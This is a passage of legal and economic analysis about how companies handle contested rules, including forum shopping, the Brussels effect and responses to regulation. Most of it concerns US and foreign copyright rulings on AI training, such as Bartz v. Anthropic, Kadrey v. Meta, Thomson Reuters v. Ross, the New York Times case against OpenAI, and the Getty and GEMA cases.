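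Critics usually say that these companies present their own interests as the public's, and Barry and Pollman accept much of this criticism. Uber pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators favoured. Tesla, which wanted to sell cars without dealers, won a New Jersey law so narrow that it helped essentially no other manufacturer. Popular support is also a poor guide when the harm falls on people elsewhere or when users do not understand the risk. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, found that customers and drivers had little independent power in the politics of Uber and depended on alliances with the company or its opponents.

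*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) offers a partial defence, treating some of this conduct as a source of democratic feedback. A law written decades ago may survive only because nobody has shown voters an alternative, and a company that breaks it openly forces a decision. This defence is strongest when legislators can undo the effects, as when a city caps ride-hailing cars years late, and weaker when the harm is irreversible.

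In *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (2017), Biber, Light, Ruhl and Salzman call much of the writing on platform companies ahistorical, because new technology has unsettled business and its regulation many times before.

### Choosing a court

A company that cannot change the law may still influence who interprets it. In 1952 Irving Kaufman, a federal judge in New York, complained of "forum shopping with a vengeance". According to *Forum Crowding*, this was the first time a federal trial court used the phrase. The beauty-products company Helene Curtis had sued in New York to have a Procter & Gamble patent declared invalid. Procter & Gamble preferred Texas, so it sued there for infringement. The case shows that a company that expects to be sued can also choose the forum, by suing first.

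The plaintiff usually chooses the court first, but the court must have authority over the defendant. A corporation can face any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its main office, but elsewhere it can face only claims connected with what it does there. Venue rules then determine which federal districts can hear the case. A defendant can ask a federal judge to transfer the case to a more convenient district, and judges have wide discretion over such requests.

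When a plaintiff sues in state court, the defendant can remove the case to federal court if it raises a question of federal law, or if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant generally cannot use the second ground in a case brought in its home state, so a company based in California that faces a state-law injury claim in a California court usually has to stay there.

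Removal and transfer coincide with large differences in plaintiffs' win rates. In the 1990s Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg studied federal civil cases that ended in a judgment for one side. Plaintiffs won 58% of the cases that stayed where they were filed and 29% of those that a judge had transferred. In disputes between citizens of different states, they won 71% of cases that started in federal court and 34% of those that defendants had removed from state court. Some of the gap must reflect differences between the cases, since a plaintiff with a weak case may have more reason to seek a favourable court. Clermont and Eisenberg controlled for the type of case and other differences and concluded that the change of forum explained part of the gap.

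The choice of court has value even if a case never goes to trial. Suppose a transfer to another court would reduce a defendant's chance of losing $100 million from 50% to 35%. The transfer is worth $15 million to the defendant, and the plaintiff will accept a smaller settlement once the judge grants the transfer.

Contracts can settle in advance where a dispute will be heard. The Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine Construction v. U.S. District Court* (2013) that federal courts should enforce a valid forum clause in all but exceptional cases. Such clauses can cover more disputes than the parties expect. IP Tech Knowledgy, a law firm's blog, describes a dispute in which MerchSource had licensed patents from Dodocase and later challenged them at the US patent office. MerchSource argued that the forum clause did not apply because the challenge did not arise from the licence, but an appeals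 court disagreed and upheld an injunction against the company. Many consumer contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which can keep a legal question out of court entirely. These contracts do not bind people who never signed them, such as an author whose book a company copied.

When many people sue over the same conduct, a panel of seven federal judges can send related cases from across the country to one judge for all proceedings before trial. The cases are then supposed to return to their original courts, but most end before that. Consolidating the cases removes the risk that several trial judges will give conflicting rulings on the same evidence. It also makes the choice of judge very important, so both sides argue over where the cases should go.

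Courts sometimes attract cases deliberately. The Eastern District of Texas, with about 1% of the US population, once handled more than 40% of all patent cases, according to *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020), a post on the advocacy blog Patent Progress. One of its judges had a quarter of the national total. The court had adopted procedures that made it easier for patent owners to get to trial, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Reilly's *Forum Selling and Legitimate Authority in the Patent System* attributes the concentration to "forum selling", meaning particular judges' efforts to bring patent cases to their courthouses.

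In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner can sue a US company only in the state where it is incorporated, or where it has both infringed the patent and maintains a regular place of business. The Eastern District of Texas's share of patent cases then fell to about 10%, so most of its earlier cases were there because patent owners had chosen it. This does not prove why its judges adopted their procedures, and speed or expertise may also have drawn plaintiffs. A similar concentration soon appeared in Waco, in another Texas district, where a single judge heard a fifth of the country's patent cases. In 2022 that district's chief judge ordered new Waco patent cases to be assigned at random among twelve judges.

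Differences between courts can be useful, because judges who see many similar cases learn the subject and different procedures allow comparison. It is harder to see what could justify judges letting a wish for more filings influence their decisions, a question raised in another review on Jotwell. Other litigants may also be harmed. *Forum Crowding* found that in some busy courts, cases with stricter rules on where they can be filed may get less attention. Reform is also risky, because Congress may rewrite the law for the whole country to correct a problem in one courthouse.

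### Choosing where a strict rule applies

A company that sells in many countries also has to decide how far to extend each country's rules. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how European Union rules spread abroad through companies' own decisions, without any treaty, and identifies five conditions for this. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a willingness to make them strict. The rules must govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than a bank's capital. The company must also find it impractical to follow different rules in different places.

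The last condition decides most cases, and it can be put as a comparison of costs. Let E be the profit a company makes in the strict market before the cost of the rule, and R its profit everywhere else. Let F be the cost of meeting the rule at all, G the profit lost elsewhere if the company applies the rule there too, and S the cost of maintaining a separate version. The company's total profit is:

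- E + R − F − G if it complies everywhere
- E + R − F − S if it splits the product
- R if it withdraws from the strict market

Applying the rule everywhere is better than splitting when G is less than S. The company stays in the strict market only if E exceeds F plus the smaller of G and S. In an invented example, E is $50 million, R is $200 million and F is $10 million.

| Kind of rule | G | S | Profit if it complies everywhere | Profit if it splits | Profit if it withdraws |
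|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | 4 | 15 | 236 | 225 | 200 |
| Remove a popular feature | 30 | 15 | 210 | 225 | 200 |
| Rebuild the product from different materials | 70 | 60 | 170 | 180 | 200 |

Companies have responded to regional laws by extending the same protections worldwide, blocking users in the region, or changing their products only where the law applies. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to consumers worldwide, while the *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. To comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, but only in the EU.

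A fourth option is to stay and break the rule. If the chance of a penalty is 30% and the penalty is $100 million, the expected profit is $220 million, which is more than withdrawal yields in all three rows and makes this the best choice in the third. Fines based on worldwide sales make this option much less attractive, because they can exceed everything a company earns in Europe. A company can also withdraw temporarily. If it launches its product a year late, it loses only that year's European profit, and by then it may know whether the rule will stay in force.

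Following the strictest government's rule everywhere works only if other governments allow what it requires. If another government forbids it, the company could lose that market by complying everywhere, so it must split the product or choose between the two markets. Such a conflict can stop the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide, even when the rule is inexpensive to follow.

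The Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's later book, objects that the EU writes ambitious rules without properly counting their costs, and then exports them. Bradford's theory explains how rules spread, but it does little to show whether they are good. It does include a partial check on expensive rules, because companies have a reason to confine a rule to Europe when following it elsewhere would cost a great deal.

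Software is a more serious problem for the theory because a company can often detect a user's country and change a setting. It can then maintain separate versions with little effort and follow the strict rule only in Europe. How easily it can do this depends on the stage at which the rule applies. A rule about what appears on a user's screen is easy to confine to one region, but a rule about how engineers build the product, such as one on an AI model's training data, may require building it twice.

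### Six responses

A company facing a disputed or conflicting rule usually responds in one or more of six ways that outsiders can observe:

- Comply everywhere: it applies the strictest rule to all its customers, including those the rule does not protect.
- Split the product: it offers different features, terms or versions in different places.
- Withdraw: it removes a product from a market, or delays the launch there.
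- Settle: it pays or changes its conduct to end a case, usually leaving the legal question open.
- Sue: it asks a court, often one it has chosen, to block a rule or declare its own conduct lawful.
- Lobby: it presses legislators or officials to change the rule, sometimes through its own users.

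## US copyright rulings on AI training

AI companies copied millions of books and articles to train their models before any American court had decided whether they needed permission. The first decisions have been mixed. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training, but disagreed about why, and one of them thought most companies in Meta's position should lose. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, a small company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material.

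### The four fair use factors

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work. An AI developer usually copies a work more than once, first when it collects the text and again when it feeds the text into the model. Without permission, each copy infringes copyright unless the developer has a defence, and fair use is the main one. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to consider:

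- The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copier has a new purpose, which makes the use "transformative", or merely replaces the original, and whether it copies for profit.
- The nature of the copied work. Novels and plays have stronger protection than computer code.
- The amount copied, compared with the whole work and with what the new purpose requires.
- The effect on the market for the original or on its value. Judges consider what would happen if many people copied in the same way, and they may count the public benefits too.

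Judges weigh the four fair use factors together without a formula, and purpose and market effect usually matter most. The defendant must prove fair use. If it fails, it can often keep using the work by paying for a licence.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is an important precedent for AI companies. Google had scanned millions of library books without the authors' permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use, even though Google had copied whole books, because search served a different purpose from reading and the snippets did not substitute for the books. Rightsholders put more weight on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a foundation that had licensed Warhol's version of a photograph to a magazine. The Copyright Alliance, a trade group for rightsholders,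 argues that this decision significantly weakens the older rulings that AI companies rely on.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, treating the company's copies as separate uses. He found that training Claude on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users.

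Anthropic had also bought printed books and scanned them for a permanent digital library. According to the summary reproduced in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025), Alsup found this to be fair use because the company had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones and had not distributed any copies.

The third group of copies came from pirate websites. Alsup held that Anthropic had no right to build its library from these and sent the claims over them to trial, as Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes passages showing he thought that pirating a book that was on sale would infringe copyright even if the company trained on it at once and then deleted it. He did not need to rest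 his decision on that view, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again.

The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well has the same effect, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same courthouse, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), a case brought by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. His opinion is nonetheless mostly unfavourable to AI companies. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can damage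 the market for the works it was trained on.

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for the plaintiffs' books. A model could reproduce the books, but neither side's expert got Llama, Meta's model, to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. Authors could also lose licensing fees from AI companies, but he refused to count these because everyone who claims fair use has copied without paying for a licence, so counting the missing fee would decide every case for the owner.

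The remaining possibility is market dilution, in which a model produces so many competing works that readers buy fewer of the originals, even though no single output copies any of them. Chhabria thought authors would often win on this argument. But the thirteen plaintiffs had not mentioned it in their complaint or their own motion, and offered only an expert's brief reference to AI-written books "flooding Amazon". They had not shown that Llama could write such books or that these would compete with theirs. Meta's expert had found no effect on the plaintiffs' sales soon after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, adding that the result affected only those thirteen people and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

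The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup judged the pirated library separately from the training. Chhabria held that Meta's downloads from pirate sites had the same purpose as the training, so they were also fair use. He left open a claim that Meta had also distributed books to others while downloading them.

The table compares both decisions with the trial ruling in the Ross case. Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025) reports which side each factor favoured in that ruling.

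| Factor | *Bartz*, training copies | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

### The argument over market dilution

Dilution matters beyond *Kadrey* because it is the theory most likely to defeat a company whose model never reproduces its training data. Chhabria reasoned that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, and that an author can lose sales to AI-written romance novels that copy none of her sentences. He rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce countless books in very little time.

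The Department of Justice took the opposite view in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation in New York. It argued that copyright protects an author's expression but not a genre, so a new work that takes no expression from an old one cannot cause the kind of harm that counts under copyright law. It also objected that Chhabria had merged two separate uses, because training in itself shows nothing to the public. The department cited the writer Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and wrote that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something for every piece she published.

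Chhabria had already answered this in part by pointing to scale. He also thought the extra competition depends partly on the copying, since a model writes better when it has trained on good books. The department's point about authority is stronger, because Chhabria's remarks on dilution were not necessary to his decision, neither side had briefed the issue properly, and no earlier court had decided a case on that theory.

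Dilution is also hard to prove. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world in which the same models exist but did not train on copyrighted books. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gardening book would sell 10,000 copies if there were no AI models, 7,000 if models trained only on free or licensed text, and 6,000 if they trained on copyrighted books as well. AI would then have reduced sales by 4,000, with the copying responsible for 1,000 of those. If models could compete almost as well without the disputed books, the author could show a jury little harm from the copying.

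Chhabria expected the effect to vary by type of work. Famous novelists would probably lose few readers, while gardening books, and especially news, might lose many. A news publisher is therefore a better plaintiff for this theory than the authors who sued Meta.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The first appeals court decision concerned a simpler product. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content to build a search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

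Ross then hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes. The trial court found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so plain that no reasonable juror could doubt it.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought in 2023 that the use might be fair, but in February 2025 he ruled that it was not. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026), he acknowledged that both issues on appeal, fair use and the originality of the headnotes, were hard under existing precedent.

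The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Westlaw's material for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete with Westlaw directly. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched. Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions.

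The ruling does not create a circuit split on generative AI. No other appeals court had ruled on AI training when the Third Circuit did, and the decisions for Anthropic and Meta came from trial judges. The products also differ, so a court could apply the same rule and find against a search engine that replaces Westlaw but in favour of a chatbot that writes new text. The Third Circuit is also not generally hostile to copying. In April 2026 it found that UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, had probably made fair use of technical standards that had become part of the law, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

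A split could develop over licensing. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for the headnotes as AI training data, whereas Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such a market for books. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

### How Meta and Anthropic obtained books

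Books are valuable training data because they are long, consistent and mostly well written. Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But some publishers did not reply, only one proposed a price, and individual authors usually hold the rights for AI training.

In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, one of the "shadow libraries" that offer books for free without permission. It first wanted to see whether the books were useful, and intended to license them if they were. In spring 2023, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It dropped the licensing effort after confirming that LibGen held most of what certain publishers could offer. In early 2024, several months after the Kadrey lawsuit began, Meta downloaded a larger collection called Anna's Archive.

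Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had copied nearly 200,000 pirated books from the Books3 dataset in early 2021, at least five million from LibGen that June, and at least two million from another pirate site in July 2022. Anthropic later grew wary, for legal reasons, of training on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who briefly enquired about licences but did not follow up. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

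Anthropic changed its method before the authors sued and more than a year before Alsup ruled, so his ruling cannot explain the change. The 2023 lawsuits by authors and newspapers against other AI companies are a more likely influence. The scanned books were the easiest for Anthropic to defend in court, but it remained liable for the earlier downloads. Alsup wrote that buying a book later might reduce the damages but would not remove the liability.

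### The Bartz settlement as a decision

Until July 2025 the pirated library was a small financial risk. Three authors had sued over ten books, which at the legal maximum would have cost Anthropic $1.5 million. On 17 July Alsup allowed them to sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners. The class covered books in the two larger pirated collections that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. These conditions cut about seven million files to a final list of 482,460 works.

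US law lets owners who registered in time claim a fixed sum per work without proving any loss. The range is $750 to $30,000, and a jury can go up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For about 480,000 works, the possible totals were:

| Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $360 million |
| $3,125, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum unless wilful | $14.4 billion |
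| $150,000, the maximum if wilful | $72 billion |

Trial was due to start in December 2025. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal against the class ruling, but on 26 August the two sides told the court they had settled. Alsup questioned the terms at a hearing in September and gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments: $300 million at once, $300 million on final approval, and $450 million plus interest after one year and again after two. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

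Alsup had already rejected the fair use defence for the pirated library, so a trial would mainly have decided how much Anthropic owed. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that Anthropic saw a 30% chance that an appeals court would undo the class or the ruling and leave it with little to pay, a 45% chance of $750 per work, a 20% chance of $5,000 and a 5% chance of $30,000. The expected cost of going to trial is then $162 million + $480 million + $720 million, or about $1.36 billion. This is slightly less than the settlement, so a company that cared only about the average would have gone to trial. But more than half of the expected cost comes from the 5% chance of a $14.4 billion award, which is more than the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised from investors. To appeal, Anthropic would normally have had to post a bond to stop the other side from collecting. The wish to avoid ruin is enough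 to explain the settlement, even on these fairly optimistic assumptions.

Settling also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's finding that training was fair use, so Anthropic kept the part of the ruling it had won. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic. They chose not to bring a class action, objecting that class settlements let companies pay a small fraction of what the law allows.

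Piracy cost Anthropic far more than buying the books would have. At $25 a copy, the works on the settlement list would have cost $12 million, less than a hundredth of the settlement, and all seven million files would have cost $175 million. Piracy did save time when Anthropic was new and its rivals were already training on books. The settlement came three to four years later, when the company could afford it. In the economic model, delay and limited assets both reduce the care that a firm takes, and both applied to Anthropic in 2021.

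### Licensing deals

Labs were paying for some content long before a court told them what they owed. OpenAI signed a deal with the Associated Press in July 2023 and another with the German publisher Axel Springer that December. Publicly known deals since then include:

- News Corp and OpenAI, in May 2024, for a reported $250 million or more over five years.
- HarperCollins and an AI company, in November 2024, for three-year licences at a reported $5,000 per title, half of it for the author.
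- The New York Times and Amazon, in May 2025.
- Universal Music and Warner Music with Stability AI, in October and November 2025, for tools that help people make music.
- Princeton University Press and Cashmere, a licensing company, in August 2026.

Several of the deals came before any ruling on generative AI, and others came after the labs had won on training, so losses in court do not by themselves explain why companies pay. Companies also have reasons to sign that are unrelated to copyright liability, since a licence can provide current news, paywalled articles or clean files. The HarperCollins price is of the same order as the $3,125 that Anthropic paid per book, although Anthropic's payment did not include any right to use the books.

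Licensing deals can become evidence against the companies that sign them. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court in New York held that lost licence fees count as market harm if a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The Copyright Alliance cites many of these deals in an October 2026 brief to show that such a market now exists. The two San Francisco judges gave licence fees no weight, so this argument helps a plaintiff much more in New York.

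### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in Manhattan in December 2023. Authors had already filed similar suits there and in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI asked the federal panel that consolidates related cases to send them all to northern California, but in April 2025 the panel consolidated twelve cases in New York under Judge Sidney Stein. Two months later, judges on the northern California court ruled for Anthropic and Meta. Stein is free to disagree with those rulings, but he must follow the appeals court that decided both *Google* and *Texaco*.

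OpenAI has also lost several pretrial rulings. According to Law360, Stein's court refused in October 2025 to strike claims that OpenAI had downloaded pirated books. In November a magistrate judge ordered the company to give news publishers 20 million anonymised user logs, and then to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about training datasets it had deleted.

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein in early September 2026 to rule without a trial that training is fair use. OpenAI relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Times replied that it could show that AI output competed with its work, which the plaintiffs in those cases had not done. In late October the news organisations asked Stein to reject the request, arguing that the companies want to freely copy entire articles, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's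 Fair Use Arguments* reports.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google had each urged the White House in March 2025, in submissions on its planned AI strategy, to protect their ability to train on copyrighted material. A year later the administration stated in its legislative recommendations that such training does not violate copyright law, and on 1 September 2026 the Department of Justice told Stein the same. The department argued that compulsory licensing would leave the market to the few companies rich enough to pay, and would favour foreign competitors. This appears to have been the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, and it is not binding, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department addressed only the training stage and did not defend downloading from pirate sites.

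On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from twenty court filings that support it, including the US government's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, points out that OpenAI left out the briefs for the other side. OpenAI also left out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which considers the training probably fair but objects to ChatGPT fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

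Stein had not ruled by early November. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, so even the usual statutory minimum would total $8.1 billion if every work qualified, more than five times the Bartz settlement. A San Francisco court may also rule on a similar fair use motion in a case over the Mosaic language models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) have supported that motion, and the court had scheduled a hearing on it for 30 October.

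### Calculated risk or reasonable reliance

One interpretation of this history is that the labs knowingly took a legal risk and put off dealing with the consequences. Meta's conduct is the best evidence for it. The company was discussing a licensing budget but gave up on licences once it found the same books free on a pirate site. It then downloaded more while authors were suing it. Anthropic kept its pirated library after it became uneasy about training on it. Neither company can have thought that LibGen had permission to distribute the books, since a New York court had found the site liable for infringement in 2017.

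The other interpretation is that the labs relied on settled law. For decades courts had allowed companies to copy whole works for a new purpose, as in Google's book search and earlier cases on the reverse engineering of video games. The law professor Matthew Sag, who has written about these "copy-reliant" technologies since 2009, thinks the government's position directly continues those cases. He has also filed briefs in favour of fair use. Both judges who considered large language models in June 2025 found the training transformative, so the labs' confidence on that point was at least reasonable.

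There was less reason to be sure of the outcome. Chhabria thought no previous case settled whether AI training was fair use, partly because Google's book search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, while a language model needs good writing. Bibas, an experienced appeals judge, reversed his own position within two years.

The evidence better fits the view that companies relied on existing law when they trained on books but knowingly took a legal risk when they used pirated copies. In the Google case, libraries supplied books they already owned, so the ruling gave little legal support to a company that took its copies from LibGen. Chhabria's ruling shows that a judge could still excuse Meta's downloads, but Meta could not have relied on it because it came afterward. There is less evidence that any company calculated the eventual cost in advance. In 2021, Anthropic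 could not have known that a court would certify a class of this size.

The distinction also affects how much a company has to pay. The limit is $30,000 per work, and it rises to $150,000 only if the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. A reasonable belief in fair use is a defence against that finding, so the lawyers' messages about deleted datasets could matter a great deal in the New York case.

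## Copyright rulings abroad and where models are trained

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. A lab that sells one model worldwide can therefore face different rulings in different countries on whether the training was lawful. American fair use rulings do not bind judges in London or Munich, and most other countries have no equally open-ended defence. Outside the United States, the early cases have depended on where the copying took place, whether the finished model is itself a copy, and whether a statute excuses the training.

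### Where the copying took place

In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI in the High Court, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Britain has no copyright exception for commercial AI training, so Stability would have had few defences if it had trained the model there. But it had trained the model on rented Amazon servers outside the UK. Getty withdrew the training claim during the trial in June 2025, admitting that it had no evidence of training in Britain (Tobitt 2025, Press Gazette).

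The High Court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful. The judge, Joanna Smith, had wording to that effect added to her order, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took its training claim to a federal court in San Francisco in August 2025.

Canadian courts have faced the same problem. In November 2024, news publishers including Torstar, Postmedia and The Globe and Mail sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the case belonged in an American court. It also argued that Canadian copyright law did not cover training on servers in the United States, as the law firm Carters explains in *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026).

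Canadian courts hear a case against a foreign company if it has a real and substantial connection with the province. In November 2025 Justice Jessica Kimmel found that the Ontario court could hear news publishers' copyright claims against some of OpenAI's operating companies. She did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covered OpenAI's training of its models, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) points out. On 13 November 2026, after the parties had spent two years on where to hold the case, the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the plaintiffs.

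Eleven days later Canada's Federal Court struck out *Clare v. Meta*, a proposed class action by four authors, because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama model in the United States. Meta made the same argument in October against similar suits in British Columbia and Quebec, which continue, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026).

The two Canadian rulings answer different questions, though they seem to conflict. The Ontario judges decided which court may hear the dispute, while the Federal Court decided whether the conduct the authors described could break Canadian law. An Ontario judge could still reject the copyright claim against OpenAI for the same reason the authors lost. The publishers could then rely on their claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which depend less on where the servers were. The Canadian Press'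 *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026) reports that a coalition including Canada's largest newspapers also sued Anthropic in Ontario in October 2026, before the appeal ruling.

### Whether a model contains copies

Training abroad protects a company much less if the finished model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on, because the company then brings a copy into the country whenever it installs the model on a local server or lets customers there download it. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions, within a week of each other, on whether a model is such a copy.

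After Getty withdrew its training claim, it relied on a British rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". The rule covers an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making it in Britain would have required unlawfully copying photographs. On 4 November Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Stability had copied photographs while making the model, but the model did not store them and never had. Getty won only on trade marks, for a few old pictures in which its watermarks had appeared.

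The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, showed that ChatGPT returned the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI answered that its models store no texts, only statistical patterns learned from all the training data, and that users are responsible for what they prompt. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. It granted an injunction and ordered OpenAI to disclose information and pay damages, in an amount to be set later.

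The courts parted ways in the following steps:

1. Evidence of memorisation. GEMA had outputs that matched its lyrics, and the Munich judges thought the texts too long and complex for the match to be chance. Getty had no comparable evidence that the model held its photographs.
2. From the output to the model. The Munich court reasoned that a model that reliably produces a text must contain it. A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for the memorised passages were often close to 100%. Smith had no such output to reason from.
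3. The form of the copy. The Munich judges did not need to find the lyrics at any particular place in the model's weights. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and a compressed music file also holds a song that nobody can read off its data. Smith had to apply a narrower question, whether the thing that Stability brought into the UK was an infringing copy.

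Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the facts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) summarises Smith's ruling as saying that a model is not an infringing copy without proof that it stored one. A claimant who could prove memorisation might win in London, and GEMA would probably have lost in Munich without its matching lyrics. Memorisation is easier to prove for some works than for others. A language model sees a famous song again and again because the song appears on thousands of web pages. Stable Diffusion's weights, by contrast, come to a few gigabytes for hundreds of millions of training pictures, or only a few bytes each. Even so, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that the model had memorised some pictures, extracting about a hundred after testing 350,000 of the most duplicated training images.

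Neither ruling is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells' case-tracker entry, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, lists the appeal as pending. Getty will argue that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, so a win would remove the need to prove memorisation. It would also expose any lab that offers a downloadable model in Britain to infringement claims, wherever it trained the model. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

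### Exceptions for text and data mining

Before chatbots became popular, several legislatures had allowed some copying for text and data mining. The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines this as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The main European dispute about these exceptions has been whether training a generative model counts as mining.

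The first German ruling on the subject came in a lawsuit by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets of links to online pictures with their captions. Developers have used these datasets to train image models, including Stable Diffusion. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs to check with software whether the caption matched it. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in September 2024 that the exception for scientific research covered the download. The appeal court agreed in December 2025 and also found that a ban on automated downloads in the picture agency's terms of use had not been machine-readable in 2021. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World still listed the case as on appeal in February 2026.

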